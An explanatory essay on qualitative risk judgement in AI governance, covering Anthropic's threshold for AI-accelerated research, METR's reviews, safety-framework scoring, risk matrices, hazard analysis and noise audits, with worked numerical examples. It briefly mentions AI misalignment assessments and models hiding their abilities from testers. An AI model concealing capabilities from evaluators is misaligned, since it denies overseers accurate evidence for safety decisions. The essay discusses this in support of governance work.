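# Qualitative risk judgement in AI governance: its costs, how to make it auditable, and how to tell genuine risk factors from pretexts

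## What qualitative risk judgement is and what it costs

Qualitative risk judgement is the practice of deciding by argument, rather than by measurement alone, how dangerous something is and what to do about it. People in AI governance rely on it to decide whether a system is safe enough to train, release or buy when no agreed number exists. A qualitative risk factor is a consideration that bears on risk but has no agreed measure, so people weigh it by argument. Examples include how willing a model is to deceive its testers and how hard it would be for a determined thief to steal the model. A numerical threshold is a measured value, set in advance, that triggers a stated action. Most decisions about advanced AI use both.

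### One decision, from threat model to public statement

A developer needs judgement most when its tests can no longer distinguish a system just below a danger threshold from one just above it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was in that position in the second half of 2026.

Qualitative risk judgement starts from a threat model, an account of how harm could come about. One threat model in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, concerns AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research, so that every other danger develops very quickly. Anthropic will treat the threshold for this threat model as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate.

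*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in August that its leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the unredacted figures and calculated that they implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR later estimated from a composite of benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This did not settle the question, because the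 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 and so included values on both sides of two.

So somebody has to argue from the figures to a conclusion. Developers do this in a risk report, which argues how large the remaining risk from their models is. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, the section on misalignment (AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend) contains a threat model, definitions, eight numbered claims, limitations and an overall assessment. According to Claim 3, severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The step from those grades to "very unlikely" is sound if the four lines of evidence are largely independent, and how independent they are is also a matter of judgement.

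Under the policy, internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final determination. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if its case relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk a developer's model adds to what other available models already pose.

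The public statement came in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. On 2 November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Zinner reports, it told them that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", on the strength of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier Anthropic had written of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. (Zinner shares the byline of his newsletter with a bot; Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă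 să se îmbunătățească singură*, which follows the technology site Gizmodo, gives the same account of the two November filings.)

### Five costs

Qualitative risk judgement can go wrong in several ways, and each has its own remedy. Critics often mention only that it is subjective, meaning that its conclusions depend on who judges, even when the evidence is the same.

Delay is the easiest cost to see. METR published its view of the 15 July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, and by then Anthropic had finished training two further internal models. A panel can be clear, unanimous, correct and fully open about its reasons and still report too late to matter. Measurement is not always quicker than judgement. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment every three months, but in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to favour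 frequent tests over thorough ones.

Ambiguity is a fault in the wording of the question. While discussing the research threshold, Anthropic's staff found a case that the text did not settle, in which overall progress is steady or slowing but still much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Two readers who agreed on every fact could have disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold. In July 2026 the company revised the text so that this case does not cross it, reasoning that such a trend may continue without accelerating. In the note explaining the change, it also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

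Noise is unwanted scatter among judgements of the same case, and bias is the average error of judgements in one direction. In an invented example, five assessors read the same file and estimate the speed-up at 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, when the true value is 2.0. Their average is correct, so the group has no bias, but whether the developer acts depends on which assessor it asked. If all five had answered 1.6, there would be no noise, but the group would be biased and all five would have missed the crossing.

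Calculations can be biased too. Blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once METR added recent internal models to the released ones. Anyone who calculated the figure from released models alone would have followed a clear rule and got the same number every time, but that number would probably have been too low.

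A decision is opaque when outsiders cannot see the evidence, the reasoning or the actual reason behind it. Opacity and subjectivity do not imply each other. METR's factor of 1.97 is the result of arithmetic, but the inputs are in a private document, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety policies of AI companies and publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 grades. The grades are subjective, and the paper admits that reasonable evaluators might disagree with them. They are also auditable, meaning that someone who took no part in the grading can retrace the reasoning from the record and test each step.

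The two faults can occur together. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but most of the reasoning behind that number is missing from the public version. Full disclosure would remove the opacity but would not produce agreement. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together.

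When people disagree in public, it is hard to tell which of these costs is responsible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared a report she described as her colleagues' work with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had apparently already crossed the threshold, as thezvi quotes her. Anthropic had said in its most recent filing at that point only that it might do so imminently. Cotra may have interpreted the policy's wording differently, which better drafting would fix, or weighed the same facts differently, in which case more judges would help. Anthropic may have had evidence that she lacked, or may have leaned towards the convenient answer. It may also just have been slower, since it announced the same conclusion within days. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

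### How safety frameworks combine numbers and words

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them. Twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting at which developers promised to do so. Frameworks usually say that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, the developer must have protections of a stated strength in place, and should pause if it cannot supply them. The wording can have legal consequences, because a Californian law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

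Anthropic relies mainly on argument. In its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone, it asks developers to make a "strong argument" that, for instance, small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using a model or stealing it. This is close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a developer has passed a threshold. It acknowledges that a drawback of this flexibility is that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. To address this, it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

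Yet the same policy bases its research threshold partly on a number, a doubled rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as two ordinary years of progress in one. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in an ordinary year, so "effective scale" grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Over two such years, it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a doubled rate means roughly an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

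Applying this numerical threshold requires several judgements. Anthropic must compare the current pace with the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also find it "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring still greater acceleration. The company may act on a doubling it only expects, which is how it reached its November determination before any released model had, in its view, met the threshold. This provision is reasonable because benchmark trends reveal faster research only after the research has happened, but it makes the decision depend on forecasts, which outsiders find harder to check than benchmark scores.

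Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two risk levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Less-understood dangers, such as a model hiding its abilities from testers, go into a separate research category, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Some levels include figures, such as one for self-improvement that refers to a generational advance in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But people still make the final assessment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that an internal advisory group reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises the leadership. OpenAI first said only that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity,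 then concluded after further evaluations that it had, as described in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", generally one per danger and without gradations. The version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues examined ties the protection of its models to a published scale of security levels from RAND, a research institute, which makes that part more measurable than OpenAI's. But it describes the capability levels as bringing a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm", and it calls its misalignment levels exploratory and gives no criteria for acceptable risk for them.

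### What the frameworks leave undefined

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, tested how much such documents commit a company to. They scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each score runs from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers divided the criteria between them for the initial scoring, and two others checked every score for consistency. Overall results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, from May 2025, and doesn't apply to the current policy.

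Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Companies did much better on one part of the criterion, where Meta earned 75% for describing in words the outcomes it means to prevent, and xAI earned 50% for giving a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. But no company gave a probability to go with the harm. A limit of a hundred deaths is much stricter if the developer will accept only a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it than if it will accept one in ten. No company documented how it had arrived at its tolerance either. Without a defined tolerance, an outsider can check whether a developer followed its own thresholds, but not whether those thresholds are in the right place.

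The paper calls its benchmark aspirational, and a company that thinks nobody can honestly estimate such probabilities will score badly on it by design. The scores reflect whether a company's documents contain a commitment, not the quality of the commitment or the company's conduct. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which finished third of the twelve. None of this affects the central observation about tolerances, which anyone can verify by checking the frameworks for the missing probabilities.

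### Error, vagueness and pretext

An undefined tolerance makes it harder to say what went wrong when a decision looks bad afterwards. An honest error is a false reason that the decision-maker believed and acted on. If later data showed that Anthropic's pace had already doubled by July, its August statement that it had not would be an honest error, provided that its staff believed it. A vague reason is too loose for evidence to contradict. Several frameworks set a threshold at "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without defining how much is meaningful, and a sincere person can write such a threshold.

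A pretext is a stated reason other than the one the decision-maker acted on. It can still be true. A company might say it is withholding a model because the model is dangerous, and be right about the danger, but actually withhold it because it lacks the computers to run it. In a mixed motive, a genuine risk and an improper or undisclosed aim both influence the decision. The redactions to METR's report show how close a decision can come to having a mixed motive. Anthropic's description of them mentioned information that could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then said that the details were commercially sensitive and that they might give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Because he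 disclosed the commercial ground, it does not count as a hidden aim. If he had not disclosed it, the decision would have had a mixed motive, and readers could not have seen the difference in the redacted pages.

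## Choosing between a numerical threshold and a judgement

Legislators face a similar choice when they regulate driving. They can set a speed limit, which is a rule, or require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed, which is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by whether somebody decides what the law requires before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. A rule usually takes more effort to write, because the drafter has to work out the answer in advance. A standard takes more effort to use, because everyone who must comply with it, or who later judges whether others did, has to work out what it requires.

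A numerical threshold is a rule in this sense, and a promise to keep risk "low" is a standard. The rule takes less work overall once people have applied it often enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company needs 500 hours to build and validate a numerical test and 20 hours to write a standard. Each new model then takes five hours to test or 65 hours to judge against the standard. The test takes 480 more hours upfront and saves 60 hours per model, so it breaks even at the eighth model. But if every model after the fifth gets close to full marks, the test no longer distinguishes them and the company never recovers those 480 hours. Numerical thresholds therefore suit frequent decisions about similar systems, while judgement suits decisions that are rare or very different from one another. The most advanced AI fits neither description well, since developers release models often and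 each may differ from the last in ways that matter.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply how it applies to their plans. A developer that knows the threshold can prepare its protections before training ends, but it can also aim to finish training just below it.

He also distinguishes the timing of a decision from its level of detail, since a rule can have fifty clauses and a standard can be a single word. If a dangerous model passes a test based on one benchmark score, the remedy may therefore be to add a second score rather than a panel. Including a number in a threshold also doesn't guarantee that it works as a rule. Anthropic's research threshold contains a number, but the company decides much of what that number means only when it applies the threshold.

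### The case for numbers

SaferAI's researchers found no developer with a fully defined risk tolerance. In the organisation's proposal for defining one, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask each developer to state the risk it will accept, preferably as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they would allow the probability of a described event instead, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

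The developer then translates its tolerance into two measurable thresholds. One is for a key risk indicator, which tracks the danger, for instance through a model's success at certain hacking tasks. The other is for a key control indicator, which tracks how well the safeguards work. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. In an invented example, a model above a given score would lead to ten serious attempted attacks a year. A developer that will tolerate one successful attack every ten years needs safeguards that stop 99% of attempts, and a developer that will tolerate one every two years needs safeguards that stop 95%. If the safeguards fall short, Campos and colleagues recommend that the developer pause development.

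This approach also reduces delay. The developer can model the risks, set the tolerance and choose both thresholds before training is complete, so that only the measurements and an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers remain. There is a precedent in aviation, where the US regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the tolerance by requiring that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies currently set their own tolerance implicitly when they choose safeguards.

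Numerical risk estimates can also be combined across developers. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out that society accepts risk from all AI companies together. If ten developers each call their risk "low", a government cannot calculate the total risk from those ratings. If each instead reported a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

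Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity the most promising field for such estimates because analysts already have a baseline of ordinary attacks, victims report many incidents, and minor harms from AI will probably appear before major ones. Three people co-wrote both the memo and the SaferAI framework, so the two documents are not independent endorsements.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out commitments for companies whose most advanced models fall under the EU's AI Act, also favours measurable criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The draft that Caputo and colleagues discuss called explicitly for risk tiers. But a criterion such as "the model scores below 60% on this test" is measurable even if nobody knows how much harm a model at 60% would do. The quality of a company's criteria depends on its risk modelling, for which the Code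 calls for "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that the Code does not define these methods, and specialists have not agreed on what they are.

### The judgements inside a number

Every numerical threshold depends on a choice of proxy, something measured in place of the harm itself. The usual proxy in AI is a benchmark score. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmark scores are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely anyone is to use it or how bad the result would be. To address this, Campos and colleagues propose asking experts which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise by ten percentage points the probability that a criminal group gets malware into a large company. Scores on such tasks can then be linked to real-world risk, but the link depends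 on the experts' judgement.

Somebody also has to choose a prior, which is an estimate of how common dangerous models are before the test, and nobody has a count of dangerous models to base it on. In an invented example, a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, a hundred models will produce eight correct flags and nine false ones, so a flagged model has a 47% chance of being dangerous. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, a model flagged by the same test has about a 7% chance of being dangerous.

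The cut-off depends on values. Someone who thinks missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as blocking a safe one should block a model when its probability of being dangerous exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad should block above 1 in 101, or about 1%. The first person would allow the flagged model, which has a 7% chance of being dangerous, and the second would block it, though both calculated correctly.

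Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to examine how far such models can be trusted. Four of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, and the paper argues for more quantification, so its list of obstacles is harder to dismiss as hostility to numbers. One obstacle is dependence between steps. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. Most current models assume no correlation, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has four steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time when the steps are independent, but 50% when they all succeed or fail together.

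Another obstacle is that a risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody put into it, so its total may be a lower bound. A lower bound can help a developer compare safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, because that requires some idea of how high the risk could be. Adding detail may not help, since each new parameter needs data that may not exist, and the result can look more accurate than it is. Modest changes to the inputs sometimes reverse the conclusion. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as insurers can with flood models, because no such catastrophe has happened. Experiments that measure how much an AI system helps novices can test individual steps of a model, but not the whole model.

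These objections apply most strongly to the absolute figure. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same three safeguards in the same order, and Jackson and colleagues regard that agreement as useful evidence. They also argue that building a model is worthwhile before anyone fills in the numbers, because it reveals assumptions and missing evidence. So quantitative modelling is currently better for helping a developer decide which safeguard to improve than for certifying that the remaining risk is below a tolerance, which is the purpose Campos and colleagues most want it to serve.

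### Words scored from one to five

Many organisations try to get the benefits of numbers by scoring their judgements. In a risk matrix, staff rate each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two ratings or look up the result in a coloured grid. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank risks without showing how far apart they are. A 4 is worse than a 2, but it may be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad.

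Multiplying ordinal ratings of likelihood and severity can produce misleading scores. Suppose each step on either scale represents a tenfold increase. A risk rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity then has the same expected loss as a risk rated 3 for both, because the two extra steps of likelihood cancel the two missing steps of severity. But the risk matrix gives the first a score of 5 and the second a score of 9.

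Cox showed in 2008 that exact numerical limits for each rating do not solve the problem, and the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains the analysis. In the invented table below, each rating covers an equal band of 20 points, so a likelihood of 39% is rated 2 and one of 41% is rated 3. Losses run from 0 to 100.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | 39 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 15.2 |
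| B | 41% | 21 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 8.6 |
| C | 21% | 21 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4.4 |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A's expected loss is almost twice B's. It also gives A and C the same rating, although A's expected loss is more than three times C's.

Risk matrices do worst when likelihood falls as severity rises. Cox proved that in such cases a random ranking can be better than the matrix's ranking. For example, a two-by-two matrix might split likelihood and loss at 0.5, on scales from 0 to 1, and be used to rate risks whose likelihood and loss always add up to 0.75. A risk at 0.375 on both scales is rated low, with an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.70 and a loss of 0.05 is rated medium because its likelihood is high, yet its expected loss is only 0.035. Every risk rated low in this set has a higher expected loss than every risk rated medium. AI risks could easily follow this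 pattern, with frequent small harms and rare catastrophes.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 faults of risk matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative assessment. Caputo and colleagues would keep a matrix as long as every category corresponds to a measured quantity. Their condition rules out arithmetic on ratings that have no measured quantity behind them, but the example of risks A, B and C shows that wide bands can still put risks in the wrong order. Assessors who have the underlying figures should multiply those. Converting purely verbal ratings into numbers gains nothing, and readers may mistake the numbers for measurements.

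### The case for structured argument

People can put a number on a danger only after somebody has thought of it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and defence. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

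STPA has four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map what controls each part of the system, including people, teams and software, and what information those controllers get back. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or in force too long or too briefly. Finally, they work out what could cause each of those failures. For example, an order to withdraw a dangerous model could come a day too late because the alarm went to someone on holiday, which no test of the model's abilities would reveal.

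Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Google estimated that correcting them in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot is only modest evidence about AI safety, because it concerned the reliability of an online service and Google made the estimate with hindsight. Mylius proposes STPA as a complement to capability thresholds and evaluations.

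In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) give a more basic reason to begin with words. To assign probabilities, an analyst needs a set of events that can be described and told apart. Drug regulators have one, because medicine spent more than a century developing standard names and tests for harm. But nobody has yet thought of some of the catastrophes that advanced AI could cause. Carpenter and colleagues also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

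They start from a simple model that insurers use, in which events occur at random and each causes a random loss:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. If frequency and size are independent, the expected annual loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. Leaving out a kind of event can make the estimate far too low, however carefully analysts measure the rest. Suppose they include an event with a 2% annual chance and a loss of $10 billion, which adds $0.2 billion a year to the expected loss. If they overlook another with a 0.1% annual chance and a loss of $1 trillion, they miss $1 billion a year, and their estimate is a sixth of the true total.

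Carpenter and colleagues therefore propose a cycle of six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely it is and what it would cost.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates as real events occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates.
5. It publishes them with the story.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle begins again.

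American insurers already do part of this work. A federal terrorism-insurance programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, time of day and wind direction. The proposal keeps the scenario writers independent of the underwriters because the writers might otherwise come to favour scenarios that are easy to price.

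Detailed stories can also reduce alarm, because a vague fear may seem less likely once someone spells out every step. But the mathematical argument for the procedure assumes that nobody forgets an imagined event and that each story has enough detail for people to estimate its probability. Real institutions will not always meet either condition.

Jackson and colleagues also find faults with qualitative methods. Scenarios without probabilities do not show a developer which danger to deal with first or where to set a threshold. Safety cases do not cover every risk or estimate likelihood. There is also no objective test of when a list of scenarios is long enough. Quantitative models share this last problem, because they leave out any scenario missing from the list they are built on.

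The choice depends on the danger. Caputo and colleagues would use numbers where modelling is possible, scenarios where the error bars are unacceptably large, and capability tests where even scenarios fail. They say some harms, including damage to fundamental rights and to public information, may never fit a numerical scale. They also say the field still needs criteria for choosing between quantitative and qualitative tiers, so for now the decision to use a number is itself a judgement.

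### What a slow judgement costs

A more accurate method can still be the worse choice if it takes too long. In this invented example, one model in ten is dangerous. Missing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units, and blocking a safe one causes a loss of 10.

Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and that missing a dangerous model loses 100 units while blocking a safe one loses 10. An instant numerical cut-off misses 20% of dangerous models and blocks 10% of safe ones. Its expected loss per model is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2.0 from missed dangers plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 from blocked safe models, or 2.9 in total. A panel that halves both error rates also halves the expected loss, saving 1.45 units, but it takes six weeks. The panel is therefore the worse choice if each week of delay loses more than 1.45 ÷ 6, or about 0.24 units.

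Combining the numerical test with the panel can work better than using either alone. Suppose the company makes the test oversensitive, so that it flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, and sends only the flagged models to the panel. The panel then sees 36.5% of all models. If it is as accurate as before, the expected loss per model is 1.45 from missed dangers and 0.135 from blocked safe models, for a total of 1.585.

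| Method | Share of models that wait six weeks | Cost of errors | Total if a week costs 0.1 | Total if a week costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant cut-off | 0% | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Panel for every model | 100% | 1.45 | 2.05 | 4.45 |
| Sensitive test, then panel | 36.5% | 1.59 | 1.80 | 2.68 |

The combination beats the instant cut-off as long as a week of delay causes a loss of less than about 0.60 units, more than double the limit for the panel alone. The figures probably overstate its advantage, because a safe model that sets off the test may also look dangerous to the panel.

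If the company holds a model back while the panel decides, users go without its benefits each week. If the model is already in use, the delay allows harm from dangerous models that the panel will eventually catch. Suppose the 100 units of harm from a dangerous model build up evenly over a year. Six weeks of use then adds about 1.04 to the panel's expected loss, which brings it to 2.49, still below the cut-off's 2.9. If the same harm builds up over six months, six weeks of use adds 2.08, and the total of 3.53 is higher than the cut-off's.

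### Designs that limit delay and ambiguity

A numerical threshold that triggers a review, like the sensitive test in the example, is easier to defend than one that decides the outcome, because it only has to be good enough to pick out the cases that deserve attention. It misses models that are dangerous in ways it doesn't measure, and these misses go unnoticed because no panel reviews those models. Developers may also train models to fall just short of the threshold. If whoever sets the threshold responds by lowering it until every model crosses it, panels will again have to review every model.

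Events can also trigger a review. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally thought that analysts should update their risk models when the evidence changes, for example when a much more capable system appears, someone documents a new kind of attack, or an important assumption turns out to be false. Reviews held only on a fixed schedule come too late when things change quickly and waste effort when little has changed. But for events to trigger reviews, someone must be watching for them and have the authority to act, and participants worried that the people who do this work have too few resources.

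A deadline limits delay directly and discourages a panel from waiting for evidence that would not change its mind, but it can also make the panel rush. If halving the time available raises the panel's error rates to those of the instant cut-off, the company gains nothing from the three-week delay. Anthropic made its comprehensive assessments less frequent for a similar reason. A deadline also gives power to whoever holds the evidence, since a developer that answers questions slowly leaves the panel less time to think about the answers. Pausing the deadline until the answers arrive removes that advantage but makes the delay open-ended again.

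For this reason, a deadline needs a stated default outcome in case the panel doesn't decide in time. With the figures in the example, releasing an unexamined model has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so blocking is slightly better. If only one model in twenty is dangerous, the expected losses are 5 for releasing and 9.5 for blocking, so release is the better default. The choice therefore depends on a judgement about how common dangerous models are, and whoever sets the default should state that judgement. A default also gives the side it favours, whether the developer or the model's opponents, a reason to keep the panel divided. The framework by Campos and colleagues has the stricter kind of default, since development stops until the developer can show that its controls are sufficient.

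A provisional decision with an expiry date lets a panel act before it is sure. The panel might allow a model to be offered to a limited group of customers for 60 days, then require a new decision. OpenAI's first verdict on Astra's cyber risk was similarly provisional. Provisional permission works badly if renewal becomes a formality, which is likely once customers depend on the product. It does not work for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights (the files that allow anyone to run it), because copies remain after the permission expires.

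No drafter can foresee every case, so ambiguity calls for a different safeguard. An override allows a named person to depart from the number or the panel's decision, and a log records who did so, when and why. The log is useful only if somebody reviews its entries together. Suppose that 18 of a year's 20 overrides released a model that the threshold would have blocked. The threshold may be too strict, or the person with the authority may lean towards release. A reviewer cannot tell which from the count alone, but has a reason to investigate. Banning overrides has a drawback too, because staff who think a threshold is wrong can still change the test conditions, drop an awkward result or repeat the test until the model passes, and an override log will not record it.

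## Collecting expert judgements and measuring disagreement

Two equally qualified panels may read the same file on an AI model and reach different decisions. An organisation can measure how much its judges disagree by running a noise audit, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. The method therefore suits AI risk, where nobody knows the true probability of most of the harms.

### How a noise audit works

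The organisation writes several cases that resemble its ordinary work and gives them to several professionals who make such decisions. Each person judges every case without discussing it or seeing anyone else's answer. For each pair of judges, the organisation divides the difference between their two answers by the average of those answers, then takes the median across all pairs. It also asks managers beforehand how much disagreement they expect.

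Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the method widely known in their book *Noise* (2021). In their main example, which Kahneman recounts in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), about 50 underwriters at an insurance company read realistic cases about insuring financial firms against fraud and put a dollar value on each. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives an example in which one underwriter sets an annual premium of $9,500 and another sets $16,700. The $7,200 difference is 55% of their $13,100 average.

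That was also the median difference among the company's underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Among the claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%. When the three authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, their median answer was 10%. Noise on this scale also occurs in criminal sentencing. In a study that Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

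Answers that are too high do not balance out answers that are too low. An insurer loses money by charging too little, which brings in unprofitable business, and also by charging too much, which sends customers to its competitors. In the same way, releasing a dangerous model does not make up for blocking a safe one.

The underwriters were pricing routine cases in a field with long experience, and they still disagreed about five times as much as executives expected. People who assess AI risk often face cases unlike any they have seen before, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more than the underwriters did, although these results don't show how much AI risk assessments actually vary.

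An AI developer could run a similar audit on its own assessors. Suppose three of them read the same evidence and estimate the probability that somebody will steal a model within a year at 2%, 4% and 12%. The pairs differ by 67%, 100% and 143% of their averages, with a median of 100%. If the developer tightens security whenever the probability exceeds 10%, two of the three pairs also disagree about what to do. If the third assessor had answered 8%, the estimates would still have been far apart, but all three would have led to the same action. The audit should therefore report both the spread of the estimates and how often assessors would act differently.

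### Separating bias from noise

When the true answer is known, the average squared error of a group of judgements splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgements. The equation holds because each judge's error is the bias plus that judge's distance from the group's average. The distances above and below the average cancel, so only the two squared terms remain.

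Panels A and B in the table below are the two groups of five assessors from the earlier example of noise and bias, in which the true speed-up in AI research is 2.0. Panel C is new.

| Panel | Estimates | Bias | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

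A noise audit can't detect bias, because the organisers compare the judges only with one another. Panel B would pass perfectly even though it has the largest error. Panels A and C would get identical results, although C's estimates are too low on average.

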